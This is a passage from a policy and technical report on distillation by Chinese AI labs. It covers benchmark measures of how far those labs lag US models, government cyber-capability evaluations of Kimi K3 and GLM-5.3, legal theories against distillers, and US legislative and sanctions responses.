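Even a reliable test would show only that a teacher's text had reached the student, not how. The text could have come from the web, as it may have for V3, or the teacher's habits could have passed through another student. American agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled Grok 4, and xAI has partly distilled OpenAI's models, so some of OpenAI's habits could have reached DeepSeek through Grok. If Moonshot distilled Claude, Inkling might contain traces of Claude that came through Moonshot's models, even if Thinking Machines never trained on Claude's answers.

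A company could fingerprint its outputs with a different secret key for each suspicious account. If another model preferred the tokens that one account's key had marked as green, that model's developer probably got the text from that account, directly or through a reseller. A general resemblance to Claude or GPT can't show which account the text came from.

None of the tests measures how much the teacher's text improved the student. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 would have matched it closely on a test of style, even though they gained almost no general ability. A student whose teacher only graded its answers might improve a lot without its outputs showing any trace of the teacher.

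Retraining a model without the teacher's outputs would show how much those outputs affected it, but outsiders don't have the training data of the labs accused of unauthorised distillation. Nvidia publishes its post-training datasets, so outsiders could try this with Nemotron by removing the examples that came from Chinese models.

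## Measured gaps between leaders and followers

So far, followers have stayed behind. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model that has led the index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. In 2026, government testers in the United States and Britain mostly found gaps of four to eight months. But these figures depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how they convert scores into months. By late summer, some Chinese models were close to the frontier on particular tasks.

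### From many benchmarks to one score

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because within one to three years the best models score near the maximum, according to Epoch AI. The ECI gets around this by borrowing from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score is

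score = 1/(1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI chooses the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known results at once, on a scale where GPT-5's capability is 150.

Suppose one model has an ECI of 150 and another 158, and a is 0.2. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155, they should score 27% and 65%. On an old benchmark with a difficulty of 130, they should score 98.2% and 99.6%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 38 percentage points on the harder benchmark but only 1.4 on the old one.

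The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version without the slope and fits it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. A 200-point lead on its scale means roughly three times the odds of solving a task (CAISI, 2026). A 400-point lead means ten times the odds, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it 91% of the time.

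Both methods assume that models differ mainly in one general ability. They work well if a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at everything, but followers' strengths can be quite uneven.

### From a score to a lag in months

Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model and finding the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. It then averages the lag across all days. The longest lag was 14 months, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. The shortest was four months.

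Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, and then it drops. Most estimates for individual models measure the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest, so they make followers look closer to the leaders than Epoch AI's average does.

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The four-month estimate used a more lenient rule than the seven-month one, counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better, so the lower figure doesn't show that the gap narrowed. If the open model had to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch AI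 estimate of the open-weight lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so if anything the gap had grown slightly.

The average gap in early 2026 was 8 ECI points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The same scores can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months.

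The scores also change as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 has an ECI of 144.6 in one Epoch AI dataset and 146.5 in a later one, a difference equal to about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

### The government tests of DeepSeek and GLM

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives some of CAISI's results, as percentages except in the last row.

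| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
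| CAISI's overall score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but was 14 to 17 points behind in the last three tests. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, is CAISI's own test and isn't public. One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned V4 for well-known benchmarks, for example by training it on similar problems.

However, GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to neglect tests that only a follower would fail. Models just below the frontier may typically be strong on familiar tests and weak on newer ones. The familiar tests are also easier, which leaves less room for a gap.

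CAISI's method has weaknesses too. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead implies that its odds of solving any task are about three times V4's, yet V4 did better on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. CAISI also gives five subjects equal weight, but two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each in this evaluation. V4 did badly on those two tests, which made up two-fifths of its score, and CAISI estimated the hacking result from only some of the tasks. A different choice of subjects could have made V4 look several months more advanced.

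CAISI isn't a neutral party, either. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the release of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 to announce that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model correctly.

The results of earlier tests were similarly uneven. CAISI (2025) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

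CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), compares the model, released in June, to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and, in hacking, to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This suggests that the lag shrank from eight months to six, but CAISI had changed its tests since evaluating V4 and dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had one of its worst results. GLM-5.2 also scored only 42% on PortBench, about the same as V4, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

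Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company's network. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

This is better evidence of narrowing, but the models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026. That month, UK AISI saw some of its largest recorded jumps in hacking ability in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A follower that is four months behind could still need much longer than four months to make the same jump.

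### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, one week after GPT-5.6 Sol. Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune that Moonshot claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), gives the fullest analysis of Moonshot's own results for K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Even on tests that Moonshot chose, K3 lost to Fable 5 more often than it won. Twelve of the benchmarks tested vision, twelve tested work as an agent and eight tested coding. None tested hacking, long documents or advanced pure mathematics.

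Other testers filled some of these gaps. The preference ratings and mathematics scores below come from The Decoder, the ECI scores from scaling01, and the hacking results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend (preference rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Close to 90% for some |
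| ECI | 155.5 (estimate) | 160 (Fable 5) |
| Exploits giving full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Code Arena ranks models by having people compare the web interfaces they build. Moonshot's K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking. If the ratings work like chess ratings, its 48-point lead over Fable 5 means people would prefer its work about 57% of the time. This is a real achievement, but appearance matters in this field, and Moonshot could easily judge its own progress.

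FrontierMath's hardest tier contains expert-level problems, and there K3 was far behind. It also scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath.

scaling01 calculated K3's ECI score of 155.5 (90% range 153.9 to 158.2) from early results, and it is not an official Epoch AI figure. That score puts K3 about level with the best American models of February, so it was roughly five months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 ranked third, the same method gives a lag of only a month and a half. That index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at.

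In the hacking tests, the choice of measure matters a lot even within one benchmark. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and earns credit for each step towards taking control of the program. K3 earned 32% of the available credit, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the last step, running any code it chose, while the strongest models reached it in about half the tasks. With 41 tasks, K3's true success rate on that step could be as high as 7%, but chance can't explain the gap between K3 and the strongest models.

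The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack once and was a large improvement on GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, which got to step 11 on average. UK AISI and CAISI called their findings preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests, so their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is quite uncertain.

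### GLM-5.3 and later measurements

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a month after K3, and the new model made the jump that K3 had missed. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws by practising in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with 84.5%, and trailed only those two on ExploitBench. If Z.ai tested the public versions of the American models, their safeguards may have lowered their scores. Government testers switch off many of these safeguards when they compare abilities.

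Anthropic's researchers then examined GLM-5.3 and wrote that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete exploits on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarised the result as close to parity. Anthropic favours restrictions on Chinese labs and gains from presenting their models as dangerous. But it also competes with Z.ai, so it has little reason to exaggerate how good Z.ai's model is.

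Independent tests also found a large improvement, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders on longer attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Followers seem to catch up sooner on single skills than on long tasks that combine many of them, as GLM-5.2's British results also suggested.

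GLM-5.3 was built mainly for software engineering, and it ranks higher there than it does overall. KrASIA reports that it came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult projects run by an outside group, while GLM-5.2 came fifth. On the broader index in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, GLM-5.3 ranks eighth of 181 models.

### When points and months disagree

A follower can lose ground in points while gaining ground in months, because

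lag in years = gap in points / points the frontier gains per year

By Epoch AI's scores, this happened to Moonshot in early 2026.

| | 27 January | 23 April |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's best model | Kimi K2.5: 148.2 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 |
| Best American model | GPT-5.2 Pro: 154.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 |
| Gap in points | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| American model Moonshot hadn't yet matched | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
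| Age of that model | 5.7 months | 5.1 months |

Moonshot improved by 3.4 points and the American frontier by 5.2, so the gap in points grew. But Moonshot also passed GPT-5, and the next model ahead of it was slightly younger, so the gap in time shrank. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but someone could have used the same data to argue that the gap was growing or that it was shrinking.

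The opposite can happen if leaders slow down, as the catch-up model predicts: the gap in points shrinks while the lag in months grows.

Gaps in percentages are even harder to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. V4 Pro was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME, but CAISI put it eight months behind overall.

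All these lags measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A policymaker may care more about how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, almost eight months after K3's release and 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. This assumes that Chinese labs keep up their recent pace. If that pace depends on learning from a leader, closing the gap would take longer after the leader stopped.

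### Unreleased models and tuned benchmarks

Comparisons of public models can miss the frontier, because leaders don't release everything they have. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but limited access to selected partners, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview at building exploits, it did so 5.6 months after Anthropic's staff got the model, 4.2 months after the announcement and 2.2 months after the release of Fable 5. Followers also have unreleased models, but they gain less from holding back a model that doesn't lead.

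Longer delays at the frontier could therefore make followers appear to catch up even if nothing had changed inside the labs. scaling01 suspects this helped K3 look so good in July, since American labs were already working on much larger models.

Tuning for public benchmarks can also hide part of the gap. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The clearest example is the difference between the two-month gap on DeepSeek's tests and the eight-month gap on CAISI's, though the tests also differed in subject and difficulty. Leaders can tune for benchmarks too, so the bias depends on how much more followers do it.

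### Separating the causes

None of these measurements shows directly why followers are where they are. Each common explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| If followers advance mainly by | Then the gap should |
|---|---|
| Distilling leaders' models | Follow the leaders' pace, shrink after a new teacher appears and grow if access ends |
| Using published research and reproducing leaders' methods | Follow the leaders' pace, but not depend on access to their models |
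| Using their own ideas and compute | Depend on the followers' resources, and eventually close if they grow faster |
| Tuning for benchmarks | Shrink on public tests but not on private ones |

The record since 2024 suggests that followers don't advance independently of leaders. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. If Chinese labs had continued at 6 points a year, they would have fallen more than 13 points further behind by May 2026. The whole gap averaged only 8 points, so they must have sped up too.

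But this doesn't show that they did it by distilling. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without example solutions. Knowing that reasoning models worked, and roughly how, could have sped up every follower even if none had used a leader's outputs.

K3's mix of strengths fits distillation somewhat better. Anthropic said that Moonshot's requests to Claude targeted coding, tool use, computer use and vision, and Moonshot's published results concentrate on the same skills. However, Moonshot would naturally collect data, train its models and publish results for whatever skills its customers wanted. K3's weakness in advanced mathematics could come from having little help from a teacher model in that subject, or from Moonshot making it a low priority.

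Estimates of training compute don't settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, so Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Moonshot also had 5.7 more months to benefit from better methods. If those methods made compute three times as effective every year, they would account for a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of almost seven unexplained. That is consistent with Ho's guess that learning from a teacher model cuts the compute needed several-fold.

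But differences of this size also occur between American companies. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than K2.5 and GPT-5, although Epoch AI estimates that it used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its estimates for both American models speculative, but if they are roughly right, ordinary differences in how efficiently labs use compute are enough to explain a sevenfold gap.

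The timing of followers' progress is also inconclusive. scaling01 noticed that Chinese labs began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation had begun then. scaling01 gives this idea little weight and offers other explanations, such as the relative ease of catching up, the index's focus on skills that reinforcement learning improves quickly, and luck. The American security agencies date the start of large-scale distillation to late 2024 or earlier.

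Several causes also changed at the same time. Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026, and its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI. It could therefore afford more chips and researchers in the same months that it allegedly distilled American models. Moonshot allegedly gained access to both Fable 5 and restricted chips in Thailand.

One of these causes, more pretraining, apparently doesn't apply to GLM-5.3. Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of its improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It still became twice as good at developing exploits in two months. But a stronger model to learn from is most useful after pretraining, so Z.ai's account could be true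 whether it distilled heavily or not at all.

If the gap grows, it will also be hard to tell how much of the change is due to distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and cited export controls and the state of Chinese chips alongside the crackdown on distillation. Isolating the effect of distillation would require followers to lose access to leaders' models while their chips, staff and knowledge of published research stayed the same.

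## Contract terms, law and government measures

Anyone who buys access to GPT, Claude or Gemini has to accept the provider's terms, which generally forbid using the outputs to build a competing model. A follower that distils one of these models therefore usually breaks a contract, but it is much less clear that it also breaks a law. Until 2026 the leaders did little to enforce their terms. Since then, instead of suing, they have mostly asked the US government to act.

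### What the terms and licences allow

The main providers' terms are similar. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, with two exceptions. Customers could use outputs to train a model that mainly classifies or organises data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell it, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from building a competing product, including by training a competing model, unless Anthropic approved. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred using the service to develop models that compete with it.

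The word "compete" is open to interpretation. OpenAI's exception clearly covers a hospital that uses GPT to train a private model for sorting its letters, but it is less clear whether it covers a university that publishes a small mathematics model. Taori and colleagues released Alpaca for academic research only, partly because of OpenAI's ban on competing models.

Licences for open-weight models are mostly less restrictive than the terms for closed models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 (2023) forbade using the model's outputs to improve language models outside the Llama family. A year later, the licence for Llama 3.1 allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, and said explicitly that users could distil it.

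Nathan Lambert of Interconnects describes the API terms that ban customers from building competing models as largely unenforced. Open-source developers used to worry that providers would cut them off for publishing datasets of model answers. But before the recent accusations against Chinese labs, Lambert knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting companies' accounts. In a lawsuit about something else, Elon Musk admitted that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

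### What a leader could argue in court

Breach of contract is the most obvious legal claim against distillation. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of the restrictions in AI companies' terms of use, and they think bans on building competing models are among the weakest.

A software licence is powerful, they argue, because copying the software without it would infringe copyright. But probably nobody owns copyright in a model's weights or in most of its outputs, so the developer has little to license and must rely on the customer's promise. State law governs such promises, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to a right to stop copying. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that the lyrics website Genius couldn't sue Google for copying its transcriptions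 in breach of its terms, because its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim. Other courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts, so the result could depend on where a leader sued.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that a House committee found vendors openly selling unauthorised access to American models on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. Someone who buys access this way may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Similarly, OpenAI's terms would not bind a lab that trained on ChatGPT answers it found on other people's web pages, as DeepSeek says it did with V3.

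Copyright gives labs little help against distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, points out that distillation doesn't copy a model's code and that an AI system can't be an author, so its outputs are protected only if a person contributed enough to them. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in an output to the customer who requested it, so they would be suing over rights they had given away. They would also be suing while AI companies defend themselves against writers and publishers who object to the use of their work as training data. Patents are of little help too, because imitating a model's answers doesn't require using a patented method.

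Trade secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from Claude. A leader's best argument would be that a distiller learns far more from millions of answers than any normal customer could. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman*, letting a trade secret claim go ahead against a competitor that had allegedly collected enough online life insurance quotes to reproduce much of a private database. Sokhansanj doubts that this reasoning would extend to distillation, because the case involved an existing database and allegations of copied code.

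Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. In September, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of extracting such reasoning. If OpenAI could prove this, it would have a better trade secret claim than Anthropic has over ordinary answers. Moonshot could reply that OpenAI hadn't protected the reasoning well enough if its models revealed it on request.

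Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, more promising. Breaking a website's terms isn't normally enough to violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it covers people who enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not people who use parts open to them for a bad reason. But in *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to get protected records from a public state website. A lab that kept returning under false identities after a provider banned it might be in a similar position.

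This fits the conduct that Anthropic alleges. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. But if a reseller created those accounts, the reseller would be the easier target, and Anthropic would have to prove that the lab knew what it was buying. The law also does not cover a company that distils a competitor's model through an account it opened honestly in its own name. American law currently restricts how a follower gets a teacher's outputs much more than it restricts training on them.

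### Why leaders went to the government

As of early December 2026, none of the companies accusing Chinese labs of distillation appears to have sued one over it. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that the companies chose to lobby instead because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation in a way that would support a lawsuit.

A lawsuit would have other disadvantages. Just Security notes that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce criminal charges against people in China, and a company trying to collect damages would face a similar problem. A leader would also have to show the other side its evidence, and perhaps documents about how it trained its own models. If it lost, other followers would know that the terms were weak.

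The government can act on less evidence. Its most discussed option is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying a listed company with controlled American goods or technology. According to Just Security, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. They can rely on classified evidence, so a company can be listed without the public learning exactly what it did.

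### What the White House has done

The White House science office took the first formal step on 23 April 2026, when its director, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum created no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a day later the State Department told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

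Competition law makes rival companies wary of exchanging information, so they find it harder to coordinate. A shared list of suspicious accounts would help OpenAI and Anthropic spot the same reseller, but their lawyers can't be sure how much the companies may share. An article in Just Security argues that regulators should explicitly allow such sharing, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

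On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. One paragraph gave security officials 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships could involve sharing intelligence, vetting staff or testing defences together. Like the April memorandum, it helps companies defend themselves but doesn't punish anyone.

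### What the bills in Congress would cover

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced on 15 April, it would have the government identify foreign companies behind "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. The president could then block transactions involving their property in the United States.

A model extraction attack means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to develop or improve another model. The extraction must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of requests, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matches the development of another model. Anthropic used much the same evidence in its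 February accusations.

The third condition makes the definition very broad, because it requires no deception. The table applies the introduced text to several cases.

| Case | Breaks the provider's terms? | Could face penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Google trains a small Gemini model on a large one | No | No |
| An American start-up trains a competing chatbot on GPT's answers | Yes | No, because it isn't foreign |
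| A French start-up does the same from an honest account | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese lab collects Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese lab trains on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | No | No, because anyone can download the model |
| A Chinese lab trains on ChatGPT answers that other people posted online | Not if it never accepted the terms | Probably not, because it didn't query the model |

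The text covers the French start-up because it applies to any foreign company that carries out such an attack, as well as to companies from China and Russia. An American company that did the same would face, at most, a claim for breach of contract.

The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes similar objections. Critics argue that terms of service are an unstable basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and can change often. They would rather sanctions require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, since it might otherwise rely on what AI companies say about their competitors.

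The bill would also require a committee of officials to vote within 210 days on adding distillers to the Entity List. As introduced, it limits the vote to attacks after the government's first assessment, which could take 180 days. The first vote might therefore cover only about a month of activity and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill. The power to block property, however, covers earlier campaigns.

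The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 in April, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby (2026). It hadn't become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. According to Just Security, the required assessment would have another benefit, because the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab.

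CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that a second, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers.

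One of its sponsors, the Republican congressman Pat Harrigan, believes countries such as China are choosing to stay six to 12 months behind while spending 5 to 10% as much. If the American AI market falters, he says, they could use the resources they have saved to "leapfrog us". The catch-up model supports part of this, since a follower that can make progress of its own overtakes a leader that stops. But the follower can turn its savings into progress only if it can buy enough chips and has researchers who know how to work without a teacher model.

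American officials keep trying to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in other countries, which suggests that the companies would use more computing power if they could get it.

### Sanctions threatened but not imposed

The US government has accused Chinese labs of distillation but has been slower to punish them. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, around the time Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese AI companies could face sanctions. But Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government hadn't put any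 Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

The US added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed to its Entity List in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The official reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), was a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, not the distillation of Claude.

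Z.ai's experience suggests that a listing has limited effect. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu AI, on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai still got enough computing power to build GLM-5.3 and, according to American agencies, distilled GPT-5.5, though it might have advanced faster without the listing. Just Security acknowledges that listed companies can still rent chips through intermediaries and overseas data centres, and that some have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

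For this reason, Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, then banning American cloud companies from providing training compute to the listed labs, and finally imposing full blocking sanctions. The later stages would affect many other businesses. A cloud provider would have to check who its customers really were, and an American company with a product built on Kimi or Qwen might not know whether it could keep using the model.

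The government has gone further on chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS's response to the April memorandum, argued that policy should address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule could leave labs with less computing power for training on the outputs they collect, though it doesn't make those outputs any harder to collect.

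### The case against broad rules

Lambert thinks even the phrase "distillation attack" is harmful, because it makes a standard technique sound criminal. He would call the misconduct "jailbreaking or abuse" and wants providers to stop it. He worries that loosely written rules would do more harm in the United States than in China, because Chinese labs would probably keep distilling while American universities and small companies would avoid anything legally doubtful.

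Lambert is particularly worried about models that other people have already built on. Congress has begun questioning American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, and he fears that legal risk could amount to a ban even if no law prohibits the models. American alternatives with a comparable following would take at least six months to build, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed systems or other subjects.

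Some of the largest technology companies agree with him. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a joint letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Caixin, it urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection, and recommended targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction. The letter described distillation as a continuation of an open-source tradition that goes back to the 1980s.

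The signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and its Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August and highlighted that it was trained using distillation. Microsoft is a less obvious signatory, because it avoided distilling other companies' models when it built MAI-Thinking-1.

Sokhansanj adds that leaders trained their models on other people's writing and benefited from published research. If they could learn from everyone else but stop others from learning from their models, a few companies would gain even more control over AI. He wants the government's testing centre, CAISI, to measure how much distillation improves dangerous capabilities before Congress passes stronger restrictions. As a reason to doubt that distillation helps much, he points out that DeepSeek had far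 fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet has some of China's most powerful models. But DeepSeek could have relied on GPT or other models instead, which weakens this evidence.

Hardly anyone in this debate defends fraudulent accounts. Lambert, Sokhansanj and the industry letter all accept action against unlawful access, and such access is also Just Security's main concern. The main disagreement is over whether a follower lab that gives its own name, pays for an account and trains on the model's answers should face anything worse than losing the account.

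### China's response

Chinese officials and state media defend distillation as normal practice. After Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, the state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said distillation is widely used to compress models. The White House also accepts that distillation can be legitimate, and Kratsios has called it a "vital part" of producing smaller open models. But Tian's defence doesn't address the allegation about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

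At the Chengdu talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. That might commit Beijing to little, because it isn't clear, even under American law, that a model's outputs are the developer's intellectual property. An agreement on fraudulent accounts and the companies that resell them would be easier to verify.

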